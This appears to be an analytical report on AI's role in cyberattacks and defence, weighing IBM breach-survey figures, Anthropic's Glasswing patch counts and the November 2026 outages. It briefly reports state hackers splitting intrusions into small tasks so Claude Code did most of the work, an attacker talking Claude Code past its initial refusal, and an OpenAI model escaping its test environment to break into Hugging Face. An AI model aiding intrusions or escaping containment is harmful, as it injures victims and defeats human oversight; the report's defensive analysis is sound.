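In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state, and it disclosed the case that November. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets worldwide, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing*. The *2026 Threat Detection Report* from the security company Red Canary summarizes the method. The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws, testing stolen logins, moving from one machine to the next and copying data out. People wrote the prompts and supervised, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

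This was an agentic attack, and it happened half a year before IBM wrote of "agentic adversaries", so IBM was right that they existed. The percentage measures how much of the work the model did, which is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. Choosing whom to spy on, for example, is a tiny share of the work in a campaign, but everything else depends on it.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats that campaign as an exception. CSIS considers a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. One person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits and study hundreds of servers. Claude Code at first refused to help with the reconnaissance, but forty minutes later the attacker had persuaded it to help and the live attack was underway. The attacker still directed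 every stage.

The Mexican case supports IBM's claims about time and cost, since one attacker did what might previously have taken a team. It supports the claim about expertise less strongly, because CSIS describes the attacker as capable. CrowdStrike, which CSIS quotes, expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most from AI. They know enough to notice when a model is wrong, but until now they lacked the staff to work on a large scale. Beginners often can't spot errors in the code a model gives them. That judgment dates from 2025 and early 2026, and beginners should have less trouble as models make fewer mistakes.

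Other attempts to use AI failed or only partly succeeded. The Russian military hackers known as Fancy Bear embedded prompts for a language model in malware, apparently to avoid detection, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness. Criminals sell each other AI hacking tools for as little as $300, but CSIS says the tools often fall short of their advertising.

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack.

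CSIS wrote its analysis after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before the summer, and concluded that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational". That was about right for April 2026. A handful of well-documented cases proves that AI agents can carry out real intrusions. IBM's release implied that attackers were commonly using them, but these cases don't prove that.

### Why it is hard to tell

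Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in such detail because the attackers' instructions had gone through its systems. Google's threat intelligence team similarly studied the Gemini prompts of government-backed hackers from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, and found them using AI to work faster at things they already did, such as translating, writing scripts and researching targets. But an AI company can see only what happens on its own service, so attackers who run open-weight models leave no such record.

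Investigators at the victim's end have much less evidence. Suppose the wholesaler's logs show that the maintenance account logged in at three in the morning, listed the files on the payment server and copied the customer records. A person, an ordinary script or an AI agent could have left the same lines. Speed is a poor clue, since criminals were automating attacks long before they had language models.

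Attackers occasionally leave clearer evidence of AI use. CSIS mentions two ransomware families, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption mistakes typical of code from WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Good models don't make such obvious mistakes, so investigators will probably recognize AI in the work of unskilled attackers with poor tools more often than in the attacks that matter most. AI also removes many of the spelling and programming habits that help investigators identify the group responsible.

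Because of this, some statistics count attacks by groups that use AI instead of attacks that use AI. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased 89% from 2024 to 2025. A gang that uses a chatbot to polish its emails could presumably fall into that category, and its attacks that didn't involve AI may then count too. The increase is therefore consistent with AI having a large effect or hardly any.

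Red Canary watches customers' computers, accounts and cloud systems for intruders, and its report covers about 110,000 confirmed threats at some 1,700 organizations in 2025. The company says that defenders have only a limited ability to tell AI-powered threats from others. It has "almost certainly" detected many threats whose creators used AI at some point, but it can't say how many. The second most common threat of the year, JustAskJacky, was a working AI chatbot that answered people's questions while running hidden commands in the background. The AI was bait and didn't carry out the attack, but someone counting "AI threats" could easily include it.

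Red Canary nevertheless thinks that AI "benefits defenders more than it benefits" attackers, though it also makes attacking easier for newcomers. Of the companies that see many real threats, Red Canary disagrees with IBM most clearly. Its view deserves some weight because its staff see daily what gets past other companies' defenses. They found that attackers who use AI still rely on familiar techniques, which the usual monitoring can catch.

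But the 110,000 threats don't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If Red Canary can't tell which threats involved AI, it can't measure how much AI helped the attackers. Its systems and staff reduced 8.5 million suspicious events to those 110,000 threats, about one in 77, and AI agents did part of the sorting. So the company has seen the benefit to defenders directly but can only guess at the benefit to attackers. Like IBM, it also sells AI-assisted defense, though its message is optimistic and IBM's is frightening. Its data end with 2025, before Mythos Preview and later models.

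Red Canary concentrates on the early stages of an intrusion and says incident response firms see more of the later ones. None of these companies can count intrusions that nobody notices. If they detect 30% of break-ins one year and 43% the next, their records show a rise of 43% even if the number of break-ins stays the same. Red Canary, for example, detected 850% more threats to user accounts in 2025 than in 2024, and it attributes the jump partly to better detection, better automation and more customers using the relevant products.

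It's unclear whether records of real attacks understate or overstate AI's importance. If AI helps attackers stay hidden, the records miss their most skillful attacks. If it mostly produces large numbers of clumsy attacks, the records exaggerate its importance. In laboratory tests, AI's ability to evade detection has improved much less than its other skills, which is a small reason to expect clumsy attacks, at least for now.

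### Whether ordinary defenses still work

Red Canary also disagrees with IBM's claim that existing defenses are increasingly outmatched. It says the same principles protect against attacks with and without AI: giving each account only the access it needs, monitoring everything, and using several layers of defense in case one fails. It expects detection of AI-powered threats to remain "business as usual".

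CSIS gives similar advice with Mythos Preview in mind. If models can find many small flaws, a company can't realistically patch every one before an attacker finds it. It can aim to keep any single flaw from leading to a full compromise by dividing up the network and limiting what each account can do. Many of the model's most damaging exploits were chains, and a defender has a chance to catch the attacker at every link. Restricting one account, the wholesaler's cheapest fix, would therefore work against an AI agent too.

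IBM still has a point if it means the defenses companies have rather than the ones they should have. All of the 110,000 threats in Red Canary's data had got past the customer's preventive controls, and were caught because someone was also watching for intruders. Many companies have no one doing that. CSIS also agrees with IBM about speed, and calls rapid patching "an operational necessity".

Organizations can know what good practice is and still find it hard to follow. IBM's investigators and testers kept finding the same basic lapses in 2025, and Red Canary admits that getting the fundamentals right "is expensive and complicated".

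## What surveys of breached organizations show

Investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI. Another approach is to ask the victims, who may know things that log files don't record. The best-known survey of this kind is IBM's annual study of what data breaches cost. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM sponsors, analyzes and publishes the study.

The 2026 edition came out on July 29. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the company reported that attackers had used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, up 56% in a year. These AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. (IBM counts attacks on a company's own AI models and applications separately. About a fifth of the organizations reported one.)

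### How Ponemon gets its numbers

Ponemon studied 602 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. A breach here means an event that may have exposed confidential records. If a thief tricks a company's bookkeeper into sending money but never touches any records, the case doesn't count. Ponemon also left out very small and very large breaches. Those it studied exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records each, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

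According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), each year Ponemon recruits a new set of organizations that resembles the previous one in industry, headcount, location and size of breach. The sample isn't random, and IBM warns that nobody can calculate margins of error from it. IBM also says that organizations that declined to take part may differ from those that agreed, and that the sample probably leans toward companies with mature security programs.

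The researchers interview people who know about the breach and its costs, such as executives, finance heads and IT staff. For 2026 they did more than 3,550 interviews, or about six per organization. They divide the costs into four groups: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath (including lawyers and fines), and lost business. Interviewees mark each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact figure, which protects confidentiality. The researchers also extrapolate part of the lost business, so the $6 million is an average of informed estimates.

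The information on whether attackers used AI also comes from the interviews. IBM's 2025 report says only that breaches "reportedly involved attackers using AI", and its description of the method sets no standard of proof. A company might report AI use because it has a recording of a cloned voice, or just because a phishing email seemed suspiciously well written.

### A quarter of which breaches

The 56% figure is the relative increase in the share of studied breaches that were AI-enabled, from 16% to 25%. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) describes this as a 56% global surge in AI-driven attacks. The study can't show such a surge, because Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organizations every year regardless of how many breaches occur worldwide. The share would have risen just as much if AI-enabled breaches had stayed level while all others fell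 by almost half.

It is also unclear whether each percentage is a share of all breaches or only of malicious ones. The 2025 report describes its 16% as a share of all breaches, including those caused by accidents and technical failures, while the 2026 press release describes its 25% as a share of malicious breaches only. Malicious attacks caused 51% of breaches in the 2025 study and 55% in the 2026 one. The 55% figure is from the full 2026 report, as cited in Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The table shows roughly how many AI-enabled cases each reading implies.

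| What the shares refer to | Cases in the 2025 study | Cases in the 2026 study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious breaches in both years | 49 | 83 | up 69% |
| All breaches in both years | 96 | 150 | up 57% |
| All breaches in 2025, malicious ones in 2026 | 96 | 83 | down 14% |

IBM most likely used the same base in both reports and described it loosely in one of them. But if both descriptions are accurate, the number of AI-enabled cases fell.

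The samples weren't random. If they had been, and if the top row is right, the rise would be somewhere between 3 and 15 percentage points, which chance alone would be unlikely to explain. The study first covered attackers' use of AI in 2025. By the next round, interviewees had spent another year reading about deepfakes and may have been readier to suspect one.

The figures for single countries are much weaker evidence. IBM says 22% of malicious breaches in the UK were AI-enabled. If the British part of the sample was as large as in 2025, 22% would be between six and eleven organizations, depending on the base used for the percentage.

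### Mostly deception

Deepfake impersonation, in which an attacker imitates a real person's voice or face, made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks in the 2026 study. AI-enabled malware made up 19% and phishing 17%.

Victims can report only the AI they notice. Suppose the wholesaler's bookkeeper gets a call in the owner's voice asking for the customer list, then learns that the owner was on a plane at the time. She can report that somebody faked the voice. If an attacker instead used a model to find the flaw in the order portal, she would see no AI use to report. Patrick Fussell, who leads the X-Force team that simulates attacks, drew a similar distinction in IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs* (2026), between AI that victims can see and AI "sitting sidesaddle with an attacker". The one-in-four figure could therefore be too low as easily as too high.

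IBM's April warning was mainly about models that find weaknesses and join them into attack paths, and a survey dominated by deepfakes provides little evidence about that. The study also covers breaches only up to the end of February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. According to IT Brew, the report opens with an unnamed frontier model that sounds like Mythos Preview, but that model can't have played a part in the breaches IBM counts.

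The press release has a similar mismatch. IBM contrasts attacks that cost "thousands" to launch with breaches that cost millions. The word "thousands" links to Axios's June article on Mythos Preview, a restricted model that produced Windows exploits for about $2,000 each in Anthropic's laboratory. IBM is therefore comparing the cost of producing an exploit with the damage from breaches that happened before the model's release, many of which began with a faked voice.

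Independent figures are scarce. The FBI, which does not sell security products, received 22,364 internet crime complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Frontier AI Threats Drive Companies to Boost Security Budgets* (2026). It received about 860,000 internet crime complaints of all kinds in 2024, so probably 2 or 3% of the 2025 complaints referred to AI, roughly a tenth of IBM's share.

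The two figures measure different things, so the FBI's doesn't refute IBM's. The FBI counts complaints from anyone who files one, including individuals who lost money to a scam, while Ponemon interviews organizations that lost records. A complaint can also refer to AI when the criminal used none, for example when a fake investment fund promises profits from AI trading. The FBI's count shows that thousands of people see AI as part of what happened to them, but it can't confirm that the share among breached companies is a quarter.

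### The extra million

IBM treats the $1 million difference in cost as the effect of AI. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the company says AI-driven attacks were "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach". (Security Management went further astray and gave the $6 million as the average for all breaches.)

The cost of breaches in which the attacker used AI should be compared with the cost of malicious breaches in which the attacker didn't. The average for all breaches is unsuitable because it includes accidents, such as an employee emailing a file to the wrong person, which tend to cost less. In the 2025 study, breaches that began with an insider's error cost an average of $3.62 million, and those that began with phishing cost $4.80 million. IBM's press releases and summary pages don't give the average for malicious breaches without AI, but the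 published numbers narrow it down.

If M is the average cost of all malicious breaches, in millions of dollars, and a quarter of them were AI-enabled at $6 million each, the rest cost on average:

(M − 0.25 × 6) ÷ 0.75

This equals IBM's yardstick of $4.99 million when M, the average cost of a malicious breach, is about $5.24 million. IBM's extra million is too large if the true average is higher and too small if it is lower. Phishing by phone call or text message was the most expensive entry method, averaging $5.29 million per breach, so the average for all malicious breaches was probably not far above $5.24 million and may have been below it. IBM's extra million is therefore probably not much too large, and it may be too small.

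The million-dollar difference could still have little to do with AI, because the victims of AI-enabled attacks weren't typical. IBM says that 62% of these attacks hit critical infrastructure sectors, most often financial services and energy. Financial services breaches of all kinds cost $6.3 million on average, more than the average AI-enabled breach.

Location could matter even more. An American breach cost $11.5 million on average, and American organizations made up 11% of the 2025 sample. If their share was the same in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. If 25% of the AI-enabled breaches were American instead of 11%, their average cost would be $1 million higher even if AI made no difference. Among 83 cases, that would require only about 12 more American ones.

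Attackers may also save their best impersonations for victims with more to lose. A company losing millions will investigate more thoroughly, which makes it more likely to discover that the attacker used AI.

In the previous year's study, from 2025, AI-enabled breaches cost $4.49 million, only $50,000 above the average. Attackers may have become much better at using AI since then, but with so few cases, the gap could also have widened because different organizations were attacked. Fussell considers it "very likely" that attackers are getting further into companies and taking more data. That is plausible, but Fussell gave no figures for it.

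Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would explain only part of the 12% rise in the average cost of a breach. AI-enabled breaches made up 83 of the 602 cases, which implies an average of about $4.83 million for the others. The AI-enabled breaches therefore added about $160,000 to the overall average, which rose by $550,000. In Britain, where more than a fifth of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, the average cost fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million.

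### What defensive AI seems to save

IBM's most encouraging result for defenders is that organizations making extensive use of AI and automation in security had breach costs $1.93 million lower than those using none (*Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, 2026). Underhill reports that the extensive users also identified and contained breaches 65 days faster. IBM's press release omits the word "extensive" and attributes the saving to any use of these tools, although only 36% of the organizations were extensive users.

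Security AI probably does account for some of the saving. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, while shorter ones cost $4.32 million, and software that sorts alerts quickly should shorten some breaches. But companies that can afford a lot of security AI also tend to have other advantages, such as enough skilled staff. In the 2025 study, breaches cost organizations with little or no shortage of security skills $1.57 million less than those with a serious shortage. That difference is nearly as large as the $1.9 million that IBM linked to AI and automation in the same study, and many of the same companies probably contributed to both figures.

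IBM's own list of cost factors suggests as much. For 2025, IBM compared 30 factors, one at a time, with the average cost of a breach, and 21 were associated with lower costs. Those 21 reductions add up to about $3.8 million, or 85% of that average. The reductions overlap because well-run companies do many of these things at once, so no company could cut its costs that far by working through the list.

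The list includes quantum security tools, which are meant to protect data against future quantum computers. Organizations with these tools had breach costs about $197,000 below average. Attackers weren't using quantum computers to break encryption in 2024, so the tools can hardly have saved that money by doing their main job. Companies that prepare for an attack that may be ten years away probably also take basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, which could explain the lower costs. Security tools based on generative AI were associated with a smaller reduction, about $163,000. IBM acknowledges that it left variables out of its analysis and can't tell how much of the results they might explain.

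The study could also understate the value of defensive AI. Every organization in it had suffered a breach, so the data leave out attacks that AI stopped completely. If AI mostly prevents the easy break-ins, the remaining breaches at companies that use it will be the harder, more expensive ones. The $1.93 million can't be read as the return on autonomous agents like the ones IBM sells, because IBM's category combines AI with ordinary automation, which security teams used long before language models.

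IBM also reported that more than half of the organizations used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. It is also unclear here whether the 18% is a share of all the organizations or only of those using agents. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that half of the breached organizations used agents to hunt for threats, and that fewer than one in five "of those organizations" used them for vulnerabilities. Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026), a blog post by a security vendor, also seems to treat the 18% as a share of those that had deployed agents. If so, only about 9% of all the organizations used agents this way, or some 54 companies instead of 108.

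On either reading, few companies were using agents for this by early 2026. The rest may still have been looking for flaws with conventional scanners, which have been around for decades.

### The May follow-up

In May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement, Ponemon asked the same 602 organizations more questions. Of the 456 that replied, 356 had heard of highly advanced models such as Mythos. IBM reported that 85% planned to spend more on security after learning what such models could do. In the original study, 64% planned to spend more after their breach.

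IBM describes the 85% as a share of "organizations" in one place and of "breached organizations" in another. The question was about the effect of becoming aware, so the base is most likely the 356 organizations that were aware. If so, the 85% represents about 303 organizations, or half of the original 602. The 64% in the original study represents about 385 organizations if it refers to the full sample.

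The 64% and 85% figures therefore describe different groups of companies. Companies that answer a second survey and follow the news about AI models probably take security more seriously than those that don't, and many of the 356 may already have been planning to spend more. IBM would have to publish the 356 companies' earlier answers for anyone to measure the effect of the news. The share planning to spend more after a breach also varies a lot from year to year, even without news about Mythos. It was 63% in the 2024 study, 49% in 2025 and 64% in 2026.

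Three quarters of the organizations in the follow-up also said the new threats had made them rethink how they use agents. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) quotes IBM's report as saying that the organizations would use more agents to sort alerts, manage vulnerabilities and test their own defenses. These answers are good evidence that security managers were worried in May, after weeks of publicity to which IBM had contributed, but they aren't evidence that attacks had changed. If the companies carry out their plans, they will find more flaws in their own systems for their engineers to fix.

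## What repair records show about defenders

A company that finds a flaw is no safer until somebody fixes it, which may take work by several groups. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in an open-source component of the furniture wholesaler's order portal. Somebody has to confirm the flaw is real, usually by reproducing it, and tell the component's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write a patch, test whether it closes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. The company that makes the portal then adds the repaired component to its product and runs its own tests. The wholesaler gets an update only after that, and has to test it with its ordering system and install it.

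AI has sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the rest of this process. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Models can also draft reports and suggest patches. Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that companies use to scan their own code, suggests a fix for each finding, but SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve the fix before deployment. Confirming a flaw and checking what a repair might break still depend largely on people who know the software. Computers have installed updates automatically for years, but companies with complicated systems often delay updates until somebody has tested them.

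### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to fix the security flaws that AI finds. At its launch in April, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies such as Amazon and NVIDIA, security firms, the bank JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organizations. The program later added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

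Anthropic said in a May 22 progress report that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Partners mostly repair their own software without publishing a count, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 they have fixed.

Anthropic itself scans open-source software, and outsiders can follow the repairs. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May counts with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the counts on November 2.

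| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of all candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

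In April, Anthropic's researchers said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. By November, the share had risen to about 2%. Anthropic had reported only 13% of the potential flaws to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they don't know about. They had patched 12% of the reported flaws, twice the share in May.

The number of reported but unpatched flaws nevertheless tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week, while maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

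The real backlog is smaller than 4,458, because the unreviewed reports include false alarms and maintainers decide some flaws aren't worth fixing. Many of the reports were also probably only weeks old. By convention, software makers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details.

In May, Anthropic gave an average repair time of two weeks for serious flaws. That is quick, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then. If the average covers only finished repairs, as it presumably does, it leaves out the slow ones, and the true figure is longer. (The Zero Day Clock's recent averages are too low for the same reason.)

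Repairs also have to wait for people to review and report the flaws. Six outside security firms check the candidates before Anthropic reports them, and Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step". By November the firms had checked 6,376 candidates, or 17% of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws may therefore have been waiting for a report, though some of them duplicate flaws that other people had already reported. If an attacker's model finds one of these flaws before Anthropic reports it, the maintainers won't have had a chance to respond.

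### Disputes over the count

The security company VulnCheck reports far fewer repairs. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217, only 15 of them since early September, when Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault (2026) repeated the lower number in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

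According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, the two counts differ because 217 findings have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck's own research supports this, since it traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic's discoveries, twice as many as the fixes it counts. A CVE entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but maintainers often publish the two together.

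VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also counts about 1,650 duplicates against the program. Anthropic did spend effort on flaws somebody else had found, but the duplicates are partly good news for the software's users, because another defender may already have been arranging a repair. They also suggest that independent searches often find the same flaws, so attackers with similar tools may find them too.

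VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 flaws that attackers have used, and it takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. The low number could also mean that the program is working, since defenders found these flaws first and released patches for many of them before publishing anything.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy after the May report, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Outsiders can check more now. By November the findings had produced 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, though some of these were not yet public. Outsiders still can't inspect most of the 37,966 candidates.

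### Paid engineers and volunteers

Vulnerabilities get fixed much faster when the people who receive the reports own the code and are paid to maintain it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has the clearest record. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities for a single release, Firefox 150. That is nearly three times the 97 patches Anthropic had counted across 281 open-source projects by late May.

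Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Security patched even more flaws: over 2,100 in three weeks, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers and coordination. Anthropic didn't publish how many flaws the companies found, so their repair rate could still be low.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. This is strong evidence that a large software maker can increase its repairs eightfold within a year, at least when AI finds the flaws. The figures don't show what share of the known flaws Microsoft fixed.

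Maintainers of open-source software have had a harder time. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports to give them time to design patches. Even a wrong or trivial report takes up a maintainer's time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. In May he described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ending up with one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck counts 34 published reports from a later series. Curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

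Curl is unusually well tested, so Anthropic's results there are probably worse than average. But the models seem to overrate severity. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview considered serious. They agreed that 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. A maintainer who gets ten reports marked urgent therefore has to read all ten to find the six or so that are serious.

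According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since October 26, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Handling reports in public saves the maintainers the work of keeping them secret and lets other people help. It also lets attackers see a flaw before a patch exists, so the policy is reasonable only if the severity rating is right.

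To ease its own review bottleneck, Anthropic has moved some of the checking to maintainers. Since October 8, open-source projects have been able to sign up to get findings as soon as the models produce them, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as one for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, checked every finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. A team that size can choose projects with responsive maintainers, so the result may not carry over to 680 projects, but it suggests that fewer and better reports would lead to a higher share of repairs.

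Money may help somewhat. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can sort reports and draft patches, but the credits don't directly pay maintainers for their time.

None of these numbers cover what happens after a patch is released. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed, and nobody seems to have published how many users have installed the 629 patches. Some companies can't install them because they depend on an older version of the software, a problem IBM's Project Lightwell is meant to address.

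### What faster patching can achieve

The last step, installation, is the one a company controls. Suppose that a flaw and its patch become public on the same day. The company's exposure is then easy to work out:

exposure window = time to patch − time to exploit (or zero, if the patch comes first)

The table uses the two times to exploit that IBM's Mark Hughes compared in May, 23 days and nine hours. They probably came from the Zero Day Clock. They are unreliable as averages for all flaws, but both are realistic for a single flaw.

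| Time the company takes to patch | Exploit after 23 days | Exploit after nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days exposed | about 29.6 days exposed |
| 7 days | not exposed | about 6.6 days exposed |

Faster exploits make faster patching more valuable. If an exploit appears after 23 days, a company that patches in seven days instead of 30 avoids seven days of exposure. If the exploit appears after nine hours, the company avoids 23 days of exposure but is still exposed for more than six. To avoid any exposure, it would have to patch within nine hours, which few companies could do without skipping their tests.

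Patching can't protect a company from a zero-day exploit until a patch is released. If an attacker has the exploit two weeks before then, a company that takes seven days to install the patch is exposed for 21 days.

An open window doesn't mean that anyone will attack, though cheaper attacks make it more likely.

### The November outages

Installing patches quickly can also do damage. Technology failures hit the United States every weekday from Thursday, November 12, to Tuesday, November 17, 2026, according to *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026). The aviation authority halted flights nationwide, a Microsoft outage interrupted email, and the National Security Agency, the government's largest spy agency, lost service on an internal network. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Apple Pay also had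 problems.

The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The newspaper cited three unnamed people who knew about the talks. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, banks and agencies had run AI models on their own systems and found a great many flaws. They knew that attackers had similar tools, so they installed too many fixes at once.

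A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, supported this explanation, telling Fortune that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches". But Warner himself called his assessment preliminary, and his statement didn't include technical findings or establish a common cause, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

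The Trump administration denied that the outages were connected. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information that they were related or that a malign actor had caused them, according to ABC News' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026). The NSA said publicly that its service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin weakened the administration's case by telling Fox News that he believed superintelligent AI was behind the failures, according to Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (2026). On November 18, Mullin told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that foreign adversaries hacking American systems had nothing to do with it.

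The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two banks that are both installing far more patches than usual can each break their own systems in the same week, with no attacker and no technical link between the failures. At the same hearing, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied that a foreign actor had organized an attack but said that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing". He added that mixtures of old and new equipment make upgrades difficult (Matishak 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). His testimony is close to what the banks reportedly said in private.

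Arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. Suppose each fix has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. A company that applies 170 fixes in a month then has about a 16% chance of at least one failure. With 1,400 fixes, the chance is about 75%, and tests skipped by hurried staff would raise it further. The real risk per fix is unknown, and companies install many fixes in one update.

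The patching explanation is plausible but unproven. Most of the organizations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong, but those upgrades may not have been security patches, and any patches may not have fixed flaws that AI found. The explanation also suits the banks, since breaking a system while hurrying to protect customers sounds better than breaking it through carelessness. Large outages happened before AI could find flaws, including the one that CrowdStrike's faulty update caused in 2024. Patching is still the most likely explanation for the banks and perhaps for the NSA, but the public evidence is much weaker for the halt to air travel.

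The strain on the people doing the repairs is better documented. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Mythos had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams "don't always have time to fully test every update". He still considered the disruption worth it, and compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. He hopes that the number of flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. That requires companies to repair flaws faster than programmers write new ones, a condition that also determines the outcome in the theoretical models.

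### Protections that don't need a patch

A week after the outages, The Next Web published its email interview with Hughes. He didn't comment on the outages, but he told Constantin that the answer to quick attackers "isn't to just patch everything faster." He advised companies to assume failure, which means planning as if an attacker will exploit some flaw before they fix it.

Hughes said in the same interview that not every attack is autonomous or even AI-driven. His advice applies however many are, because a company that has planned for an intruder is also better off when the intruder is a person with a stolen password, whom patching wouldn't stop. IBM has a product for this too, since its Autonomous Security agents are meant to contain intruders. But Anthropic, which would have good reason to recommend more scanning, gave similar advice in May. It told companies to patch faster and to use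 standard controls from government bodies in the United States and Britain, which help "without depending on any single patch landing in time".

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach. The wholesaler can put the order portal on a separate part of its network and allow it to send only order numbers and delivery dates to the rest of the company. An attacker who takes over the portal then has no direct connection to the payment server. Isolation can also be temporary. If the wholesaler learns of a serious flaw on a Friday, it can block the affected page with a virtual patch, or take the portal offline for the weekend and accept orders by phone.

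In the exposure-window example, suppose the company needs 30 days to patch but blocks access to the flaw after one day. If the exploit takes nine hours, the exposure falls from about 29.6 days to about 0.6, provided the block works. A company could be safer with a quick block and a slow, well-tested patch than with a seven-day patch and no block. Blocks are also easier to undo than patches. If a new rule stops the shops from ordering, somebody can usually remove it in minutes. But blocks are less reliable than patches, because an attacker may find another way to reach the flaw.

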